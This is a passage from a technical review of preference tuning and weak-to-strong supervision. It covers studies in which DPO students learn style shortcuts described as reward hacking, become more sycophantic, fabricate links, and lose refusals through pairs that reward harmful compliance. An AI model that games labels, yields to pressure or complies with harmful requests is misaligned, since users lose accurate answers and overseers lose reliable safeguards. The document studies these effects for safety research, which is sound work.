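| Wrong | Wrong | 71.9 | 57.1 |

(The text gives only the highest and lowest maths scores, so the middle two rows show a range.)

All four students finished above the starting maths score of 71.1, including the one trained to prefer wrong answers to right ones. If the contrast between right and wrong answers were the main source of the gain, reversing it should have lowered the score.

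A rough calculation separates the two possible influences, assuming that one depends on which answer the label favours and the other is the same either way. The right-over-wrong gain of 1.9 points is then the sum of the two effects, and the wrong-over-right gain of at least 0.8 points is the shared effect minus the label effect. The label therefore accounts for at most 0.55 of the 1.9 points, and the shared effect for at least 1.35.

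When Geng and colleagues reversed the order of two generators, the average fell by 0.7 points instead of rising by 0.4. The same calculation gives 0.55 points for the effect of order and −0.15 for the shared effect. Order may therefore matter by about half a point in both experiments, with the results differing only in the effect DPO has regardless of order. The comparison is loose, since reversing two generators also reverses every difference in their style and ability, while here a single model wrote both responses.

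The experiment doesn't establish Lee, Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning instead of the final answer. Right answers probably come with better reasoning on average, so wrong-over-right pairs should usually favour the worse reasoning too. The right-over-right and wrong-over-wrong pairs give even more reason to doubt the conclusion. The experimenters describe no selection rule other than correctness, so nothing made the chosen response better than the rejected one, yet students trained on these pairs also improved. Yao and colleagues' wrong-over-wrong pairs were different because a judge had picked the less wrong answer.

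Part of the shared gain may come from checkpoint selection. The experimenters kept the best checkpoint of each run before the loss settled, which tends to raise every score, and they give no error bars. Training on the same pairs with random labels would measure the shared effect directly. Until someone runs that control, a gain of one or two points from DPO on maths is weak evidence that the student learned from the difference between the responses.

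DPO may also treat the two responses unequally. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) reports that, late in DPO training on reasoning problems, the preferred responses stop gaining probability while the rejected ones lose it rapidly. If most of the change comes from making rejected responses less likely, which response is rejected should matter more than which is preferred. The STEM scores are weak evidence for this. The two students trained to reject wrong answers averaged 57.2, compared with 56.7 for the two trained to reject right answers.

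Rejecting wrong solutions also has a drawback. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that right and wrong solutions to a maths problem often share much of their text. When the right solution is always preferred, DPO keeps pushing the wrong one toward zero probability, which can make the model less likely to produce the sound steps it contains. This could be one reason right-over-wrong pairs had such a small lead.

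### Selecting pairs by their reasoning

If most pairs contain little useful contrast, a small selection of good ones should work as well as the full set. Lee, Zhou and colleagues tested this with chosen responses from s1-32B and rejected ones from s1-3B. For each of the five qualities, they trained students on the 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps in the judge's ratings.

Training on as few as 1,000 pairs raised scores by up to 2.3 points on hard maths tests, 2.0 on easier ones and 0.8 on STEM. On the hard maths tests, the student started at an average of about 56.4% and reached 60% with the full set of 16,500 pairs. Students trained on 5,000 pairs came within 0.65 points of that 60%, so less than a third of the pairs brought most or all of the gain. Selecting pairs by step coherence most consistently gave the best or nearly the best result.

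These results don't show how much the selection contributed, because Lee, Zhou and colleagues compared their subsets with the full set but not with 5,000 pairs drawn at random. DPO often stops improving after a moderate amount of data, as the Olmo 3 developers found on some tests, so a random subset might have done nearly as well.

The ranking of the five qualities is also less informative than it looks, because the subsets overlap. Step coherence and strategy coherence share 87% of their top 1,000 pairs. Factuality and signal-to-noise share only 28%, so the judge does distinguish some of the qualities. But step coherence may do well mainly because it tracks the overall quality of the reasoning.

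Selecting pairs this way also means relying on a capable judge again. The judge here, GPT-OSS-120b, has about fifteen times as many parameters as the student and rated every response five times. A developer without such a judge would have to use the average quality gap between the generators.

### What different pairs of models teach

Yao et al. and Lee, Zhou et al. chose what would differ within a pair. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* instead compares pairs from different model families. The student, Qwen3-8B, was trained with DPO on answers to GSM8K's 7,473 training questions. The larger model's answer was always the preferred one. The scores are averages over MATH, GSM8K, MMLU (broad knowledge) and GPQA (graduate-level science).

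| Training data | Larger generator | Gap to smaller generator | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 58.7 | 11.4 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3 4B over 1.7B | 62.7 | 9.3 | 74.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B over 1.5B | 67.2 | 11.9 | 77.2 |
| All three pairs, trained together | – | – | 74.9 |
| All three pairs, trained separately and merged | – | – | 79.3 |

This is a cleaner test of learning from weak data than the one with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, because the student started ahead of every generator on all four benchmarks. It also shows that the average gap is a poor guide to how much the student improves. The Llama and DeepSeek pairs have almost the same gap, but the Llama pairs raised the student's score by 0.8 points and the DeepSeek pairs raised it by 4.7. This may be because the DeepSeek answers were better, or because the DeepSeek models specialise in long reasoning and their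 pairs differed in ways that mattered more to these tests. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

For each pair of generators, the experimenters trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, and left the student's own weights unchanged. Each adapter amounts to a change in the student's weights. The merging method rotates the main directions of these changes into alignment, averages them, and adds the result to the student as a single adapter. Across three random seeds, the merged student's average score was between 79.3 and 80.2. Averaging without rotation gave only 76.5, below the score from the DeepSeek pair alone, so the benefit depended on how the adapters were combined.

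The same approach worked for search, where the model writes queries, reads the retrieved passages and answers. Qwen3-8B initially averaged 50.7 on seven question sets. The best single pair raised the average to 53.7, and merging four pairs raised it to 58.0. Joint training on the same pairs gave 52.8, with almost the same number of training steps (227 and 225).

The pairs are worth keeping separate partly because they taught conflicting habits. The experimenters measured how often the student verified information and how often it adapted its searches to what it had found. They had Qwen3-32B label the student's behaviour on 500 questions, then checked the labels themselves.

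| Student | Verifies information | Adapts searches | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57% | 24% | 50.7 |
| Qwen3 4B over 1.7B | 76% | 15% | 52.9 |
| Search-R1 7B over 3B | 5% | 89% | 53.7 |
| Both, merged | 61% | 57% | 54.8 |

The Search-R1 pair raised the score most but nearly eliminated a habit that seems useful. The Qwen3 pair strengthened that habit and weakened the other. Training on a single quality gap can therefore improve one skill while weakening another, and the average score shows only the net effect. Merging the adapters kept about half of the gain in adapting searches but only about a fifth of the gain in verification, though both habits remained more common than before training. It is unclear why averaging weights works so much better than training on the combined data. The experimenters have no theory that predicts which adapters will combine well.

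### Misleading pairs and damaged formats

The ZeroSearch pair lowered the student's score, which shows that two models from the same family can differ in a way that doesn't help the student. ZeroSearch models learn to search using results made up by another language model, which gradually makes them harder to use. The experimenters suspect that the 7B and 3B versions learned different things because they practised with differently simulated results. If so, the 7B model would be better overall without being better at the same skill. Pairs from a second family of models that practise without a real search engine failed in a similar way. The experimenters did not test their explanations directly, but the results suggest checking how two generators were trained as well as how large they are.

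Training on a useful gap can also damage something that both responses do well. In the search task, the student has to put its queries and final answer inside special tags. DPO reduced the share of correctly formatted responses from 97% to 83%, even though the experimenters had removed badly formatted responses only from the chosen side, which should have taught the student to use the tags. If both responses lost probability during training, as in the cases Razin and colleagues studied, the format they shared could have become less likely too.

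Replacing DPO with ORPO, a loss that also trains the student to reproduce the chosen response, restored the rate to 97%. The search results are therefore partly due to imitation, but imitation alone doesn't explain them, because SFT on the chosen responses from the Qwen3 pair lowered the average from 50.7 to 48.5.

Format also affects the reasoning scores. The experimenters examined 60 GPQA questions that the student trained on the DeepSeek pair got wrong and the merged student got right. In 35 of them, the first student had failed to stop or to give its answer in the required form. In one case it had reached the correct conclusion, then repeated the same doubt 59 times until it ran out of space. (The paper calls these a random sample of errors, but the merged student led by only 2.3 points on GPQA, so it can't have corrected all the errors in a truly random sample.) Much of the gain from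 merging on this test may therefore come from finishing answers more reliably rather than reasoning better.

### How often the larger model is right

GPT-4o agreed with the size heuristic on 80.5% of Geng and colleagues' pairs, but a judge's agreement doesn't show that the answers are correct. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* checks the labels against known answers by exact match, which counts a response as right only if its final answer is the same as the reference. A pair can test the label only if exactly one response is right.

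| Task | Pairs that can test the label | Larger model is right in these pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (3 pairs of models) | 19–24% | 66–67% |
| Search (4 pairs of models) | 18–21% | 85–89% |

For the two DeepSeek models, this means that the preferred answer was right and the rejected one wrong in about 16 of every 100 pairs. The reverse was true in 8, and the two answers did not differ in correctness in the other 76. Training on these pairs still improved the student by 4.7 points. Labels that are right twice as often as they are wrong do provide a useful training signal, and Yao and colleagues also found that gains depended little on label accuracy. But because so few pairs differed in correctness, much of the gain may come from other differences between the answers.

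The true error rate on reasoning may be lower than the rate in the table. According to the paper, both answers were wrong in most of the pairs that couldn't test the label. That is hard to reconcile with the two DeepSeek models' GSM8K scores of 83.6% and 70.2%, since both should usually be right on questions of this kind. Exact-match grading may have rejected correct answers written in another form. If so, the 66% figure partly reflects differences in format as well as in correctness.

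Differences in style can be far more consistent than differences in correctness. Curci and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell chosen from rejected GSM8K responses using only formatting, such as bold text and symbols that mark the final answer. For one pair of generators, the classifier separated the two perfectly. A student trained on such pairs receives a consistent signal about formatting and a much noisier one about which answer is right.

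## Unwanted traits carried by preference pairs

When one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, any habit that distinguishes the two models helps predict which response was chosen. DPO strengthens all such habits in the student, as the formula for two fixed generators implies. Some are easy to see in the training text, such as a way of marking the final answer, but others barely appear there and become noticeable only in a different kind of conversation.

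### How much one habit gives away

Suppose a classifier has to identify the chosen response in a pair, and sees only whether each response has some feature, such as a boxed final answer. If exactly one has the feature, the classifier picks that one. Otherwise it guesses. Curci and colleagues derive its accuracy from $p_C$, the share of chosen responses with the feature, and $p_R$, the share of rejected responses with it.

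Let $a$ be the share of pairs in which only the chosen response has the feature, and $b$ the share in which only the rejected one does. The classifier is right in the share $a$, wrong in the share $b$, and right half the time in the remaining pairs:

$$\text{accuracy} = a + \tfrac12(1 - a - b) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(a-b).$$

Pairs in which both responses have the feature add equally to $p_C$ and $p_R$, so $a - b = p_C - p_R$. If the feature is more common in rejected responses, the classifier does better by picking the response without it. Its best accuracy is therefore

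$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\lvert p_C - p_R\rvert.$$

Suppose C boxes its final answer in 80% of maths solutions and R does so in 30%, independently of each other. Only the chosen response has a box in 56% of pairs (0.8 × 0.7), and only the rejected one does in 6% (0.2 × 0.3). In the other 38%, both responses or neither has a box, so the classifier can only guess and gets half of them right. Its accuracy is 56% + 19% = 75%, which matches the formula for a gap of 50 points.

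The same formula applies to correctness, which may predict the label much less well. With the two DeepSeek generators in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, only the preferred answer was right in about 16% of pairs, and only the rejected one in 8%. A classifier that knew which answers were right would guess the label correctly 54% of the time. A student can lower its loss by learning either feature, but in such data a habit like the box would predict the label more reliably.

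The formula doesn't depend on the number of pairs. Using ten times as many prompts would give a more precise estimate of the 75% but wouldn't lower it, because C and R would repeat the same habits on the new prompts.

Overall rates can also hide a habit. Suppose C uses headings in 70% of maths answers and 20% of chat answers, while R uses them in 20% of maths answers and 70% of chat answers. If the data contain equal numbers of maths and chat answers, headings are equally common in chosen and rejected responses overall. A classifier that uses only headings to tell chosen from rejected responses is then right 50% of the time, but one that also uses the topic is right 75% of the time. The student receives the prompt, so it can learn to add headings in maths and drop them in chat.

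Using varied generators can shrink the gap. If half of the boxed-answer pairs came from two other models with rates of 30% and 70%, the gaps of +50 and −40 points would average +5, and the classifier's accuracy would fall to 52.5%. Curci and colleagues show that a large pool of generators removes the clue entirely if the labeler ignores the feature and the feature is unrelated to quality. Either condition can fail. For example, if better models tend to write longer answers, length remains a clue however many models are in the pool.

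A student can learn to favor an irrelevant feature even when it appears equally often in chosen and rejected responses. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes two ways in which DPO picks up irrelevant style. The first is a difference in average style between chosen and rejected responses, which affects the student from the first training step. The second is a correlation between style and content across pairs, which can remain after the averages match. That paper and *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) both add pairs that differ in style but not in the quality that matters, so that the student learns not to prefer a response for its style.

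### Single pairs against a judged pool

Curci and colleagues tested their argument on the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, in which a judge ranked responses from many models. They kept the prompts but replaced the responses with those of one larger and one smaller model. They did this with five such pairs of models from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families, and trained students with length-normalised DPO for 1,000 steps of 128 preference pairs.

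The contrast was largest for OLMo2-1B-SFT, the 1B student mentioned earlier, for which the original data were designed. The judged data added 4.80 points, while single pairs lowered the score by 0.14 points on average and the best single pair added only 0.67. Most of the difference came from IFEval and GSM8K, where the judged data added 7.8 and 6.3 points.

The other students were publicly released chat models. The table shows how their average scores on seven benchmarks changed. Curci and colleagues trained two of the students on only one of the single pairs.

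| Student | Judged pool | Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | Average of five single pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.15 | +0.55 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +1.64 | +0.82 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | −1.02 | +0.15 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | +1.14 | −2.99 | – |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | −0.71 | +0.14 |
| Aya 23 8B | +1.77 | +0.76 | – |

The judged pool beat the Qwen3 pair for every student. Mistral 7B is a partial exception, since two other pairs matched or slightly beat the judged data (+0.53 and +0.80).

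The training settings explain some of the near-zero results. Learning rates that suited the judged data often damaged students trained on single pairs, so Curci and colleagues also tried much lower rates. A low rate avoids damage partly because it changes the student very little.

To see whether the students were learning shortcuts, Curci and colleagues tracked the share of pairs in which the chosen response had the higher log-ratio during training. This share was about 27% higher with single pairs than with the judged data, and the margins were larger too. The students learned to predict the labels very well without improving much on the benchmarks, which Curci and colleagues call reward hacking. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a real difference in quality between a 32B and a 0.6B model would also make labels easy to learn, and a judge's inconsistent labels would make them harder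 to learn.

Length is one obvious shortcut. The chosen response was longer in 81% to 87% of the Qwen3 and Gemma 2 pairs, compared with 55% in the judged data. But it was longer in only 44% to 48% of the OLMo 2 pairs, which also did poorly.

For one of the OLMo 2 pairs, Curci and colleagues trained a classifier on eleven features of GSM8K answers, such as bold text, bullet points and the symbols that mark the final answer. It scored a randomly drawn chosen response above a randomly drawn rejected one 83% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With another pair of generators, the separation was perfect. Model-written text is often this recognisable. In *Style over Substance* (2026), a simple word-frequency classifier identified with 99.5% accuracy which of seven systems had written a description of someone's emotions.

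These results show that a style shortcut was available, but not that it caused the poor scores, because Curci and colleagues didn't remove the style differences and retrain. They also don't report how well the same classifier does on the judged data.

### Adding generators without a judge

If shortcuts are the problem, using more models to generate responses should help even without a judge. Curci and colleagues built two mixed datasets to

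 test this. The first used seven models from the earlier tests, and the largest ones wrote the chosen responses. The second used nine models from several families. Size is a poor guide to quality across families, so they sorted these models into three tiers by their scores on IFEval, GSM8K and a coding benchmark. The chosen response in each pair came from a model in the better tier.

| Student | Average single pair | Best single pair | Seven generators | Nine generators | Judged pool |
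|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +1.32 | +0.79 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +1.64 | +1.21 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.98 | +0.11 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.80 | +0.49 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

The nine-generator data beat the average single pair for three of the four students, but beat the best single pair for only two. A developer usually can't know in advance which pair will be best, so protection against a bad pair has some value. The gains came mostly from IFEval, where the four students improved by 2.3 to 9.1 points.

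Variety may not explain the whole gain. The nine-generator data also used different models and ordered them differently, with IFEval as one of the benchmarks used for the ordering. The seven-generator data are a cleaner test because little besides the mixing changed. Their results ranged from 0.04 points below the average single pair to 0.39 points above it. For three of the four students, the judged pool still scored far higher than both mixtures.

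### Why single pairs worked elsewhere

Geng and colleagues matched judged data with single pairs on two students, Tülu-3-8B-SFT and OLMo-2-7B-SFT. Student size doesn't explain why Curci and colleagues got different results, since three of their students also had 7B or 8B parameters. The generators don't explain it either. The pair of Qwen3 32B and 0.6B added 5.7 points to a 7B student in *Olmo 3*, but it changed the scores of five students by only −0.14 to +0.67 points in the tests by Curci and colleagues.

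One difference is how much room the students had to improve. The successful students came straight from SFT, while the 7B and 8B students in the newer tests were finished chat models, which gained less than two points even from judged data. This can't explain the result for OLMo2-1B-SFT, which also came straight from SFT and gained a lot from judged data. A 1B student may learn differences in reasoning less easily than differences in format, but no one has tested this.

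Chosen and rejected responses can also differ in length. In Geng and colleagues' best data, chosen responses were slightly shorter than rejected ones. The Olmo 3 developers filtered their final chat pairs by length. Curci and colleagues did not filter by length, although their loss partly corrects for it.

The benchmarks differ too. Part of Tülu-3-8B-SFT's gain came from AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge scores open-ended answers, and Curci and colleagues used no benchmark of that kind. But most of the gain remains without AlpacaEval 2, so the choice of benchmarks explains only part of the difference in results. Geng and colleagues also trained on about twice as many pairs and kept the best of several runs.

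Nobody has changed these factors one at a time. The evidence so far supports using a single pair with a student that has just finished SFT, after checking for length and formatting differences, but not using single pairs as a general replacement for a judged pool.

### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

A pair that raises benchmark scores can still teach a harmful trait, such as sycophancy. To measure sycophancy, Blank and colleagues chose 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly. They followed each answer with one of eleven objections, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that an expert disagrees. None of the objections named an alternative answer. The sycophancy rate is the share of cases in which the model switched to a wrong answer.

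Blank and colleagues tested Olmo 3 7B Instruct after each of its training stages and trained other versions on parts of its preference data.

| Olmo 3 7B model | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| After SFT | 12.5% |
| After DPO on all the data | 31.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 33.0% |
| DPO on judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| DPO on Qwen3 32B over 0.6B only | 38.1% |
| DPO on the same pairs with labels reversed | 0.6% |
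| SFT on the chosen responses | 21.3% |

(The paper's text gives 35% for the Qwen3 pairs, and its detailed results give 38.1%.)

Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen responses, gave in 13.6% of the time, while Qwen3 0.6B gave in only 0.6% of the time. The student trained on their responses ended up almost three times as sycophantic as Qwen3 32B. Delta learning relies on the same kind of extrapolation, but here it amplified an unwanted trait.

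The comparison is cleaner for a second student, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, because only the responses changed. Its rate started at 11.4%, and DPO on its original judged data lowered it to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues replaced the responses to the same prompts with those of the two Qwen3 models, the rate rose to 27.0% instead.

The training data contain almost nothing that resembles the test. Only 4% of the examples are conversations with more than one turn. A search found eleven in which a user corrects a fact, and the model did not give in to a false correction in any of them. Blank and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 rate whether each response agreed with an opinion or assumption in the prompt, and about 6% of both chosen and rejected responses did. When only one response in a pair accepted a false assumption, it was chosen just 10.6% of the time, so on the surface the labels favour correcting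 the user.

The effect also occurred with six other preference losses, which produced rates between 32% and 45%, although two of the students trained with these losses often failed to give a readable answer, so their figures are less reliable. SFT on the chosen responses produced less than half the increase that DPO did, which suggests that most of the trait came from the contrast with the rejected responses.

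The 0.6% from reversed labels supports this explanation, but reversing the labels isn't a remedy. That student learned to prefer a 0.6B model's answers, and its accuracy on the full set of multiple-choice questions fell from 56.3% to 39.3%. In about a fifth of cases it gave no readable choice within the length limit.

### What the generators' rates predict

Blank and colleagues also trained fifteen students on pairs from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families. As noted earlier, the log-ratio of the generators' rates explained 76% of the variation among these students.

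Much of that fit depends on Qwen3 0.6B. Its rate is by far the lowest, so the six datasets that include it have the most extreme ratios. Across the other ten datasets in the published results, the log-ratio explains less than a fifth of the variation. One of these ten contradicts the rule. Qwen3 14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3 4B (5.3% versus 6.7%), but training a student to prefer the 14B model's responses raised the student's sycophancy rate to 24.5%.

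The OLMo 2 models fit the rule better. The smaller model is more sycophantic, at 46.4% against 27.1% for the larger. Preferring the smaller model's responses raised the student's sycophancy to 17.9%, and preferring the larger model's left it at 11.9%. A large ratio between two generators' rates is therefore a good reason to worry, but it is hard to predict what the student will do when the ratio is near one.

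How to interpret the trait also depends on the objection. Blank and colleagues tested six more objections in which the user names a wrong answer. Qwen3 0.6B, which almost never gave in to the vaguer objections, switched 59% of the time, slightly more often than Qwen3 32B at 54%. So the small model isn't firmer in general, and may repeat itself when the user offers no alternative. The Olmo 3 student already switched in 97.5% of these cases before DPO, and in 96.7% afterwards.

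The change during DPO was therefore in how the student responds to objections that suggest no answer. The student may have picked up the larger model's readiness to act on an instruction to reconsider, which helps when the first answer was wrong but does harm when it was right.

### Searching for the responsible pairs

If a few pairs cause an unwanted trait, removing them would eliminate it. *In-the-Wild Model Organisms* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) presents a way to find such pairs. The method measures how DPO changed the model's internal activity on test questions, then ranks each training pair by how closely the difference between its chosen and rejected responses matches the direction of that change. Xiao and Aranguri applied it to OLMo 2, which had learned during DPO to comply with harmful requests that included a distraction. According to Blank and colleagues, removing the 30,000 highest-ranked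 pairs reduced that behaviour by 63%.

The same method hardly reduced sycophancy in Olmo 3, even after Blank and colleagues removed 60,000 of about 260,000 examples. This may be because many pairs each carry a little of the signal. Students trained on random samples of the size-ordered data reached sycophancy rates of 14.3% with 10,000 pairs, 27.3% with 50,000 and 33.0% with 100,000. A random sample of about 75,000 pairs would be enough to reproduce the released model's rate. This fits the argument from fixed generators, because more data from the same two models strengthened the trait instead of averaging it out.

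Blank and colleagues then tried to concentrate the signal using logit-linear selection, which scores each pair by how much an instruction shifts a model's probabilities toward the chosen response. Here, the instruction was to yield to social pressure. Training on the 25,000 highest-scoring size-ordered pairs made students at most three points more sycophantic than training on 25,000 random ones. The same method did raise sycophancy when applied to Tülu 2.5, an older and more varied dataset.

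*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirms that Tülu 2.5 pairs selected this way can pass sycophancy or broader misalignment to several student models, although the pairs look unrelated to either. The paper's own method searches for a written instruction that would make a model predict the preference labels well. If the instruction describes a trait, the data may be teaching that trait. The method could reveal a diffuse trait before training, but it doesn't remove it.

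Filtering has also had disappointing results outside preference tuning. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes attempts to remove unwanted behaviours from an Olmo model by deleting the SFT examples that seemed most responsible, and compares this with deleting examples at random.

### Olmo's changing values

Many traits besides sycophancy could shift. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, tracked the values that Olmo 3 7B Instruct expresses at each stage of training. Safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO.

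*Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a LessWrong post on the same question, describes the test, which consists of 43,960 requests that each set two values against each other, such as playfulness and sensitivity to mental health. A judge rates how far the response favours each value, and a Bradley–Terry model ranks 265 values from these ratings. Reinforcement learning after DPO changed the ranking little, possibly because it rewarded only answers that a program could check.

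Sun and colleagues then tried to predict the changes without training. For each preference pair, they computed the difference in the model's internal activity between the chosen and rejected responses, and compared it with a direction that represents each value. The predicted order of the changes had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual order. But most of the change came from the model refusing fewer requests, and the method may have detected only that.

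In another experiment from the post, the experimenters trained Olmo on 16,000 of its preference pairs, and then on the same pairs with the labels reversed. The reversed labels produced larger and more predictable changes, toward refusal and safety-related values. The contrast was the same size in both runs, so the student's starting point must influence how much it learns.

The other used HH-Harmless, a dataset in which the chosen responses are safer than the rejected ones but both are much less safe than what Olmo would write. Training on these pairs made the student less safe. The experimenters think this happened because even the chosen responses were far less safe than the student's own. At least for safety, training on correctly ranked pairs can make a student worse when both responses are poor.

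### Predicting behaviour from the data

The interpretability company Goodfire has tried to find the unwanted traits a dataset would teach a model before anyone trains on it. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) studied Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train Olmo 3. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each roughly corresponding to a concept. Within groups of similar pairs, they counted how much more often each set of features appeared in chosen than in rejected responses.

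They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci and compared its answers before and after DPO. The counts explained 90% of the variation in how much the features changed. For features tied to one kind of prompt, they explained 58%, partly because many of these kinds of prompt make up only about 0.1% of the data. Both models answered prompts from Dolci itself, so the 90% doesn't show that the method would predict changes in a different setting, such as the objections that Blank and colleagues used.

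The search turned up several unwanted lessons:

- In some pairs, the chosen response goes along with a harmful request presented as fiction, and the rejected one refuses.
- Prompts about sensitive topics favour responses with many links, and after DPO the model invented most of the addresses.
- Prompts with grand but meaningless ideas about physics favour responses that praise the user.
- In a small group of fan-fiction prompts about characters whose flatulence kills fish, the chosen responses write the scene and the rejected ones decline.

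The pairs that reward harmful compliance made all four models in the study, from 7B to 70B, refuse fewer harmful requests after DPO. The models also refused fewer harmless requests, so the change was partly an improvement. Similar pairs may have contributed to the loss of jailbreak resistance in the student models trained by Geng and colleagues. Geng and colleagues took their prompts from Tülu 3, and Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports the same weakening of safeguards after training on the Tülu 3 data.

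Unlike Blank and colleagues, Bhalla and colleagues at Goodfire found little change in general sycophancy when they trained Llama on Dolci. Sycophancy rose only on the physics prompts. The two groups used different tests, and Goodfire's SFT model already scored high on sycophancy, which left little room for an increase. Olmo 3's sycophancy had also reached its limit on objections that named a wrong answer, and Blank and colleagues found the large increase only on objections that did not name one.

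### Fixes during training

Bhalla and colleagues tested four methods for stopping a student from learning an unwanted concept. They first planted traits, including a habit of mentioning goblins, in 5% of the data and found that the methods could greatly reduce these traits. They then tried the harder task of restoring the refusals that DPO on the real data had weakened.

| Fix | How it works | Effect on refusing harmful requests |
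|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Removes examples or words that carry the concept | Can block the loss but not strengthen refusals further |
| Reward shaping | Adds or subtracts a score for the concept in DPO's implicit reward | The most consistent improvement across models |
| Activation steering | Adds the concept to the model's internal activity during training, so that it needn't learn it | Worked better on rejected than on chosen responses |
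| Inoculation prompting | Asks for the concept in the training prompt, then drops the request in use | No consistent improvement |

Reward shaping kept much of DPO's gain in general ability, and stronger shaping produced more refusals. The method requires a reliable score for the target concept. The researchers could build one for refusal because the models already represented it clearly.

Overlapping concepts were harder to separate. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce one kind of formatting, such as bold text, the use of tables and emojis usually fell too. That may be welcome for style, but the same side effect could remove a useful trait. For the behaviours tied to particular prompts, the best fixes lowered the average rate, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable. Filtering out the objectionable fan fiction did not fully work. The researchers found many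 more such examples in the SFT data and suspect that other fiction in the preference data reinforced what the model had already learned from them.

This work was possible because Ai2, the institute that built Olmo, published every pair and the intermediate models. Ai2 (2026) notes that Goodfire could trace part of the lost safety to individual examples and test changes against the original training stages. A developer who generates preference pairs with closed models still has the pairs and can inspect them.

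The easiest precaution, taken before any of these fixes, is to choose generators with similar rates of sycophancy or let a judge select from a varied pool, as Blank and colleagues recommend. For the first option, the developer only has to test both generators before generating the data. But this works only for traits that someone thinks to measure, and few developers would have tested for the fish.

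## Supervising models that are stronger than their supervisors

Every experiment so far ended with a test that someone could mark. Developers used benchmarks with known answers to choose the better generator, decide when to stop training and see whether the student had improved. They can't do this when a model works on problems that nobody can solve or check. Supervising such a model is a problem for scalable oversight, which *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of how weaker supervisors can guide stronger systems when direct supervision is costly, unreliable or incomplete.

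A weak supervisor can contribute weak labels or weak outputs. Weak labels are judgments of answers that may themselves be excellent. Some of these judgments are wrong because the supervisor can't always tell a good answer from a bad one. Weak outputs, as used in delta learning, are poor answers ranked by quality. The ranking is mostly right, but none of the answers is good enough to imitate. Research on weak labels began earlier and has produced more theory.

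### Measuring what weak labels achieve

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied the problem by putting a small model in the place of the human supervisor. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples, mistakes included. A larger pretrained model then learned from those labels alone. A copy of the larger model learned from correct labels, and its accuracy served as the ceiling. The result is a fraction called the performance gap recovered:

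$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}.$$

If a supervisor is right 60% of the time, a student trained on its labels is right 64% of the time, and the same student trained on correct labels would be right 80% of the time, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 4/20, or 0.2. A student that merely copied its supervisor would score 0, and one that reached 80% would score 1.

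On standard language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was very weak and the student had used many orders of magnitude more computation. On chess puzzles, the fraction recovered fell as students grew larger. Results were worst for reward modelling, where the student learns to predict which of two ChatGPT responses people prefer. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on this task, which would mean an accuracy of 62% in the example above. Of the three tasks, reward modelling is the most relevant to preference tuning, because a reward model has to judge open-ended answers.

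The PGR becomes unstable when the ceiling is close to the supervisor's accuracy. In one test by Le and colleagues, the model trained on correct labels beat the supervisor by less than 0.1 percentage points, while the student beat it by 0.82 points, so the PGR was about 10, or 1,000%.

Better methods have since recovered much more of the gap in a small setting. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a 0.5B model to supervise a 4B one on chat preferences. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then reached 0.97 in five days, which Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* calls almost the entire remaining gap.

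Unlike a real supervisor, the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and have them scored against correct test labels. Using these scores to choose among hundreds of attempts relies on knowledge of the right answers, even though the student never trains on them. Wen and colleagues carried two methods over to maths and coding. One worked on both, and the other failed on coding. A third transfer, to Claude Sonnet 4 and a production dataset, improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

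Many of the agents' methods used the strong model's existing knowledge. One method, which had a PGR of 0.78, prompted the untrained 4B model to pick the better response in each pair, with several wordings of the prompt and the responses in both orders. It estimated from the answers which weak labels were likely to be wrong and corrected them before training. Wen and colleagues think this method failed at production scale because the base model's preferences were too weak to correct the labels.

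### How a student can outgrow its labels

Several papers from 2026 explain weak-to-strong generalization as elicitation, meaning that the labels bring out knowledge the student acquired in pretraining. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a version of this for a simplified model. Let $w$ be the student's parameters, $v^*$ the correct ones, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{weak}}$ the loss on the supervisor's labels. Near the correct parameters,

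$$\langle \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{weak}}(w),\; w - v^*\rangle \;\geq\; \mu\,\lVert w - v^*\rVert^2 - \phi\,\lVert w - v^*\rVert.$$

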